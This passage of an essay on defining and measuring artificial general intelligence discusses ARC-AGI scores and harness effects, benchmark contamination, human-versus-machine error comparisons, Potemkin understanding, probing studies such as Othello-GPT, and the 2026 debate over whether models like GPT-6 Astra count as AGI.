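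The total score is less informative than the separate scores for each ability. With equal weights, a model could score 90 out of 100 while being unable to remember anything it learned the day before, and few employers would consider such a worker close to useful. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure the mental abilities that educated people commonly have, and left specialised professional knowledge to other tests. They do not claim that the score predicts usefulness at work.

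### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's 2019 paper also introduced a test of skill-acquisition efficiency, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a red shape slides towards a blue one until they touch. In another, a diagonal line bounces off an obstacle. Here is a much simpler invented puzzle with one-row grids, in which each number stands for a colour and 0 is blank:

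| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 0 2 0 0 | 0 2 2 2 |
| Example 2 | 3 0 0 0 0 | 3 3 3 3 3 |
| Test | 0 0 5 0 | ? |

The colour spreads to the right-hand edge, so the answer is 0 0 5 5. The solver has to get the size of the grid and every square right.

The puzzles require only knowledge that developmental psychologists think people are born with or learn very early, such as a grasp of objects, goals, small numbers and basic geometry. They involve no words and no facts about the world. People made most of the puzzles by hand, and Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 private so that developers could not prepare for them. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle, but no machine-learning method of the time seemed able to make progress on them.

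Chollet thought that a program that did as well as people on ARC might be able to learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and compared it to the hopes Newell once had for chess.

Progress was slow at first. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

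These scores don't measure efficiency as fully as Chollet's definition requires. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, therefore publishes the cost per task on its *Leaderboard*. But cost reflects the computing a model uses during the test, while Chollet's formula counts its prior knowledge and practice. Language models are trained on a large part of the internet before they take the test, and under the rules in Chollet's 2019 paper, a system with much more built-in knowledge than a person should not take such a test.

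### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with simple video games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. People with no preparation solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

The scoring rewards players for needing few actions. For each level, the score is

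(human's actions / model's actions)²,

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure is for the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that finished every level with twice as many actions would therefore score 25%. A total of 62.7% could mean that a model finished everything with about 26% more actions than the human, or that it matched the human on most levels and failed the others.

The best score in the first reports was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A revision of ARC Prize's paper in April gave 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores of later models, some of them collected by the blogger Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, rose quickly:

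| Model | ARC Prize's common harness | With the company's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (March 2026) | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

EconoTimes, a news site, still gave the same two figures for Astra on 28 October 2026.

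### Why one model has two scores

The harness can make a large difference in a long game because it controls what information the model keeps from earlier moves. In July, ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI reran the test with two settings it offers to all its programming customers. One keeps the model's reasoning from step to step, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of cutting it off when space runs out.

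With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, almost five times the official 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the gain as a tripling, so OpenAI was probably comparing the new score with a different baseline. In one game, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels, while no leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

Astra's two scores have a similar explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it scored 62.7%, at a cost of $26,000, on the Standard harness, which let it carry forward notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's memory. The model was the same in both cases, so the gap does not show a difference in its underlying reasoning, since forgetting a plan between moves can also lower a score.

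The 62.7% score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, while the 99.9% better shows what it can do with good software around it. Neither harness gave Astra the solutions. Chollet rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as testers report them and the cost.

In an experiment with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had built for that game, but 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who built the harness had evidently supplied much of the skill. OpenAI's memory tools instead partly substitute for long-term memory, an ability on which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero.

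ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, with good reason given the test's design. The games cover a small part of what people do. The score leaves out how much training went into the model, so it does not show that Astra learns as efficiently as a person overall, even if it needs as few actions in a new game. Chollet also admitted in 2019 that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict performance at anything else. The Remote Labor Index provides one check on this, and Astra succeeded on only about a fifth of its freelance projects. OpenAI's definition of AGI requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, but, as EconoTimes points out, OpenAI published no GDPval result for Astra.

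### Can a test stay new?

Developers who know a test's format can train for it without seeing any of its questions. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. ARC Prize credited the model's high score to better reasoning, and noticed that the model translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which no earlier model had done.

Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games, Witness, gave a more mixed result. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it was statistically level with Fable 5, which it had clearly beaten on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one game, built from common mechanics, before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test cannot show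 what Anthropic used for training. Better reasoning and practice on the format could both have contributed.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the related worry that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. Continually producing new kinds of test could address this. Legg and Hutter suggest generating environments at random, but Chollet warns that developers could reverse-engineer any fixed program that writes the tasks. He suggests that independent testers invent variants of a game, keep them secret from the developers, and then measure how much practice the trained system needs to learn each one. For a Go program, the variants might have different boards or capture rules. AlphaZero's success at three games doesn't show how much practice a trained system needs to learn a new game, because each network started from scratch.

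A test is hardest for developers to train a model for when it first appears, so first scores are valuable, but they can be too low. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was so low that the model seemed barely able to play the games, partly because the software kept erasing its reasoning.

### Are people general?

*Levels of AGI* and *A Definition of AGI* both use people as the standard. Chollet does too, although he thinks human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. He compares it to physical fitness, which lets a person run, swim and climb but not survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a very simple rule. Chollet still favours a human standard because human tasks are the only range researchers can currently define and test.

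Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take the same limits as a reason to give up the word "general". They point out that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best chess player ever, is poor at chess compared with an ordinary computer program, and that people think he is good because they compare him with other people.

Hassabis and Elon Musk reply that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

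Goldfeder and colleagues are right that human ability is not general, but this is only a minor problem for a test that uses humans as its standard. Someone who asks whether a model could replace an office worker does not care whether it can echolocate. Replacing "general" with "human-level" would mostly fix the definitions they call inconsistent. They anticipate this reply and answer that the name matters, because a field that aims to copy people may neglect useful things that people cannot do. A test based on human abilities would miss AlphaFold's ability to predict protein structures, for example.

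### The case for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that generality is the wrong goal. They base this partly on the No Free Lunch theorem, under which any two learning methods perform equally well on average across all possible problems. A method can do better on some problems only by making assumptions that fit them, and it will then do worse on others. They add that a system with a fixed amount of energy and computing power can get better at one task by using it all on that task.

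The theorem is weaker support than it looks, because it covers every possible problem, including vast numbers with no pattern at all. Chollet notes that the problems people face are not spread evenly over that range, so a method that suits ordinary problems could be good at nearly all of them. The argument from limited resources is better, but it assumes that tasks compete for those resources. When tasks draw on the same knowledge, training on one can help with another, and in mathematics a general model caught up with the specialists. AlphaFold and Stockfish fit the argument much better than the mathematics example does.

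Goldfeder and colleagues instead want "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to outperform people at anything important they do, and can also do useful things people can't. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new tasks, which is close to Chollet's measure. A trained AlphaGo or AlphaFold would fail this test because it cannot learn a second task without engineers. MuZero's training method comes closer, but it needed billions of frames for its best Atari results.

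This definition still leaves the problem of choosing tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues reject OpenAI's definition partly because testing it would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks. But testing whether a system can learn "anything important" would also take a long list of tasks, and someone would have to decide what is important.

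## Do errors no human would make show that a system lacks understanding?

Against the ring attack, KataGo repeatedly lost large groups that a beginner would have saved. AlphaFold 3 left ATP in a binding site that no longer suited it, and language models missed exam questions after a small change to the options. Critics often take such errors as proof that the system never understood the task. Their argument runs roughly like this:

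1. The system fails on an easy variant of a task that it had seemed to master.
2. Anyone who understood the task would get the variant right.
3. So the system does not understand the task, and its earlier successes came from matching patterns in its training data.

The conclusion follows only if a system either understands a task or only matches patterns, with nothing in between. The two premises also need checking, because an error can have causes other than a lack of understanding.

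### Knowing something and showing it

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is the knowledge or ability a system has, from performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" despite knowing the past tense of "swim". But someone who speaks only English and can't follow a sentence in Mandarin doesn't know the language.

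To tell these cases apart, researchers remove whatever else might be causing the errors and test again. Babies may drop their toys because they don't know that things fall, or just because they have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore used puppet shows, which the babies only had to watch. The babies stared longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on something, as if the floating surprised them.

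A second test can also strengthen the evidence that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, perhaps because their vocal tracts can't make the sounds. One project therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. He learned some signs and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, which makes it more likely that he lacked the ability to learn a language.

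Firestone wants researchers to treat machines the same way. He describes networks that mistake a cat for a dog after changes to the image too small for people to see. In one experiment, researchers altered the image to fool networks that viewed it through a model of the human retina. The changes that fooled these networks also made the cat look like a dog to people who saw it only briefly. In another experiment, people looked at meaningless patterns that networks had labelled as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, and people who also had to choose from a list agreed with them more often than chance would predict.

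One remaining difference was that nine image networks were at or near chance at judging whether two abstract shapes were the same, which people find trivial. Firestone thinks the networks lacked this ability, because they could easily tell whether two shapes touched and had the same two answers to choose from as people did.

KataGo's weakness looks more like this case than like a slip, because the program usually lost to the attacker even when it searched for over an hour per move.

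### People who understand also fail

In 2006, the world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik overlooked that a computer program, Deep Fritz, could checkmate him on its next move. Many club players would have seen the threat. Kramnik understood checkmate, so someone who understands a task can still get an easy version of it wrong. But his mistake was rare, and an opponent could not have made him repeat it.

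Visual illusions are closer to KataGo's error because they happen every time. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of the same length look unequal because the arrowheads on one point inwards and those on the other point outwards. People still see the difference after they have measured the lines. This does not mean they fail to understand length, because they can trust the ruler over their eyes. KataGo had no such independent check, because its search looked further ahead but evaluated the positions it reached with the same network that was making the mistake.

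A weaker, more defensible premise is that someone who understood a task would not keep making the same mistake when they had plenty of time and a way to check their work. To argue from this premise that a machine lacks understanding, a researcher has to show that the machine makes the error systematically and had a fair chance to avoid it.

### Judging models by human standards

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, argue that researchers often skip this step with language models. They describe two kinds of anthropocentric bias, which means applying human standards to a machine without good reason. One kind, auxiliary oversight, is assuming that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test meant to measure that ability.

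For example, researchers can ask a model which is better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They can also check which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. The second method often gives better results. A model can evidently keep track of grammar and still be poor at answering questions about it.

Comparing people with models can also mislead when the two are prepared differently. In one study, people handled complicated nested sentences better than language models did, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

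A dispute over whether language models can reason by analogy is harder to settle. It concerns puzzles that show how one string of letters changes and ask for the same change to another string. If ABCD becomes ABCE, for instance, then IJKL should become IJKM. Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that models did well on such puzzles, but Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled. They concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that a scrambled alphabet requires counting positions in a list, which models did unreliably unless they could run a program to do it.

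Webb's reply is reasonable, because a model could detect that the last letter moves one place along and still pick the wrong letter. But critics can fairly complain that almost any failure can be excused this way. An excuse is convincing only if the model succeeds once researchers remove the obstacle. Millière and Rathkopf give one clear case, an experimental model that can run its input through the same layers any number of times before it answers. It had to fill the gap in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". After a few passes it rated "jars" the better answer, and after more passes it rated "glow sticks" better, which is correct.

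The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is the assumption that a system can't be really competent if its method is unlike a person's. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a program with a general method for addition can add, even if no person would add that way, while a program that only looks up stored sums cannot. They think competence should be judged mainly by how widely the method works.

Critics can also set the human standard too high. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the philosopher Cameron Buckner's word "anthropofabulation" for comparing a machine with an inflated idea of what people can do. Anyone who says that no human would make a certain error should therefore test some humans, and the study of altered medical questions did not test any.

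### Potemkin understanding

The best version of the critics' argument is about what exams can show. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that people misunderstand things in only a few ways, so a short exam can work by testing for the usual misunderstandings.

A haiku is a poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables. Suppose people who get this wrong think either that the middle line has 8 syllables or that any three lines make a haiku. The table shows whether someone with each idea would call a poem a haiku.

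| Idea of a haiku | 5-8-5 poem | 5-7-5 poem about rain | 5-7-5 poem about numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes | Yes |
| The middle line has 8 syllables | Yes | No | No |
| Any three lines will do | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5-7-5, but never about numbers | No | Yes | No |

Among people, only those with the correct idea reject the 5-8-5 poem, so that one question is enough to test them. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a question, or the smallest set of questions needed, a keystone. But a model might have the idea in the last row, which no person would have. It would then pass the test and still be wrong about haiku. They call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

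An interpretation is a function f that labels each example as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct one. A set of questions S is a keystone if the only human interpretation that agrees with f* on S is f* itself. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with f* on S but not everywhere. The paper concludes that human exams are valid for models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do. This is slightly too strong, because an exam would still work for a model with strange misunderstandings if its questions revealed all of them.

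To find out how common the problem is, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. For each concept a model defined correctly, it then had to judge whether examples fit the concept, write new examples, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit.

| Model | Errors in judging | Errors in writing | Errors in editing |
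|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The paper doubles the error rates for judging so that guessing scores 1. Its overall figure of 0.55 therefore means that the models misjudged about 28% of the examples, while guessing would misjudge half.

Students can also recite a definition without being able to use it, so a definition alone is weak evidence of understanding even in people. To address this, the researchers also required models to judge several examples correctly. Models that passed this longer test did only modestly better on further examples, which supports the paper's argument.

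The lack of a human comparison is a bigger weakness, because the whole argument depends on which errors people make. Mancoridis and colleagues looked at examples of the errors and judged that people who understood the concepts would not make them, but they needed scores from people to show this. Some questions asked whether a Reddit post showed a particular psychological bias, and people who understand the bias might well disagree about that.

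The study also tested whether models' answers are consistent with each other. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not rhyme. When the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later to classify it, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time. The paper treats this as a sign of incoherent concepts. But the rhyme example also resembles "I swimmed yesterday", because GPT-4o had the knowledge to spot its own mistake.

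The results for reasoning models partly support both readings. OpenAI's o3-mini contradicted itself only 1.5% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 2%, so some of the incoherence may disappear when a model can check its work. But in a harder test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and marked the answers. They marked answers wrongly or contradicted themselves about 31% of the time overall, and o3-mini did no better than average. Claude, for example, correctly worked out that two people were third cousins and then marked its answer as incorrect. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and models from late 2026 may have very different error rates.

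### Looking inside the network

Researchers can sometimes find a model of the subject inside a network, even when the system's behaviour can't show whether it has one. In the board game Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 grid and turn over any opposing discs they trap. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves, such as F5, D6, C3. The training data included no boards or rules, yet almost all the moves the model predicted were legal.

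The researchers then trained another small network, called a probe, to work out what was on each square from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The probe was usually right. A probe can pick up information that a network does not use, so they also changed that activity to represent a board with one disc flipped. Othello-GPT then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have reached that position. It was therefore using an internal record of the board to predict moves.

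Mitchell doubts that this is a proper model of the game. In her 2025 essay *LLMs and World Models*, she cites a later analysis suggesting that such a network relies on many separate rules, each for particular squares and situations.

A study of planets found a clearer gap. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their positions very accurately. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is

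F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers trained the network a little further so that it would output forces, then looked for the formula that best fitted its answers. They got complicated formulas that bore little relation to Newton's, and a different formula for each sample of solar systems.

The network's excellent predictions of orbits are poor evidence that it could handle other problems that Newton's law covers, such as falling apples and tides, because rules for continuing an orbit don't apply to them. Testing the network on forces may still be unfair, since it could predict paths without them. Johannes Kepler also predicted the planets' positions well, decades before Newton explained them.

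### Understanding part of a subject

Training rewards a network for whatever improves its predictions, which may be only part of what a person would learn. One hypothetical addition program has memorised 90% of the sums of two whole numbers below 100. Another adds each column of digits correctly but never carries a one to the next column, so it gives 32 for 17 + 25.

| Program | Numbers of up to two digits | Numbers of up to four digits |
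|---|---|---|
| Memorised sums | 90% correct | about 0% |
| Adds columns without carrying | 55% correct | 17% correct |

Two random digits add up to 9 or less 55% of the time, so the second program gets 55% of the shorter sums right. The longer sums have three columns that might need a carry, so it gets only about 17% (0.55³) of those right. The second program makes an absurd mistake in nearly half of the shorter sums, but it has learned much more about addition than the first. Both "it understands addition" and "it only matches patterns" would be misleading descriptions of the second program.

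Real networks can also mix a rule with memorised answers. Millière and Rathkopf describe networks that learned to add numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. One network had formed a general method, but answers it had memorised earlier interfered until further training removed them. Its wrong answers during that period did not show that it lacked the method.

KataGo's theory of groups may be partial in the same way, if it counts liberties correctly for branching groups but wrongly for rings. Knowing which groups it gets wrong is more useful than deciding whether it understands Go, because a player then knows when to trust it.

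### Are current models generally intelligent?

Many of these disagreements recur in the public debate over general intelligence. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4, called the model an early but incomplete form of AGI because it could do so many kinds of task. The paper also reported that the model planned badly.

In a 2026 comment article in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues went much further and argued that current language models have general intelligence. According to an article by Johnson for their university, they sort the evidence into three levels. The first is ordinary conversation, where judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads, and the third is revolutionary science. They think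 models have reached the first two, and that few people ever reach the third.

They also argue that nobody should require an AI to be perfect, to know everything or to think as people do, since no individual person meets the first two requirements. They point out that people have false memories and biases, in reply to the objection that models state falsehoods. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a system without errors, but a weaker one to Mancoridis and colleagues, who object that models make different kinds of error from people.

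In *AI and the human mind*, a published reply, Vannacci (2026) objects that people built language models and know how they work. He argues that predicting the next token is enough to explain what the models do, so we need not suppose they are intelligent. But next-token prediction is the task that training rewards, and knowing the task reveals little about the methods a network learns to perform it. Othello-GPT was also trained only to predict the next move in a list, and it kept a record of the board to do so.

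The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a different objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, arguing that a large enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He accepts that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but says the example still shows that good answers are not sufficient for intelligence. He concludes that we should also consider how a system produced its answers. He is right about that, but how a system works can count in its favour as well as against it. A language model is far too small to store every possible reply, so when it answers enough new questions correctly, it must be using something more general than a table.

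Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuse Chen and colleagues of lowering the standard for AGI. They say AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, which good benchmark results do not establish. In one of their examples, people and language models rate news sources. The models' ratings often matched people's, but people became less confident when evidence was thin or conflicting, while the models tended to stay confident. This difference matters in practice, even to someone who does not care whether a machine thinks like a person.

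Some critics mainly ask whether models think like people. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) examines Centaur, a language model trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. Its makers suggested that it could contribute to a unified theory of the human mind. Da Pelo and colleagues found that, in one standard task, other language models could predict people's choices about as well after only reading about the task. Centaur's accurate predictions therefore do not show that it works as a mind does. This is a strong objection to using Centaur as a theory of psychology, but it does not show that language models lack general ability, since a system could be very capable without working like a person.

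The launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 restarted the argument. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Goldstuck reports in *AI is now superior to humans* that when reporters pressed him, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and said he personally thought Astra qualified. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, also declared that AGI had arrived, but Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or further evidence.

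Astra's results weaken some of the earlier criticism. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, in the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people on average, and that it wrote compact notes as it played on the state of the game and what each control did. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of the world, called this vindicating and the system impressive, but denied that it was proof of AGI. His main question was how robust the ability is. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended work.

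In November 2026, the blogger Zvi made a similar complaint about OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He wrote that it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants. His impression comes from using the model and reading other people's comments, and nobody measured it under controlled conditions. A person who could solve such problems would rarely misread a simple request. But if Astra does the work well once the user spells out the request, then the ability it lacks is guessing people's intentions, and its mistakes are no reason to doubt its mathematics.
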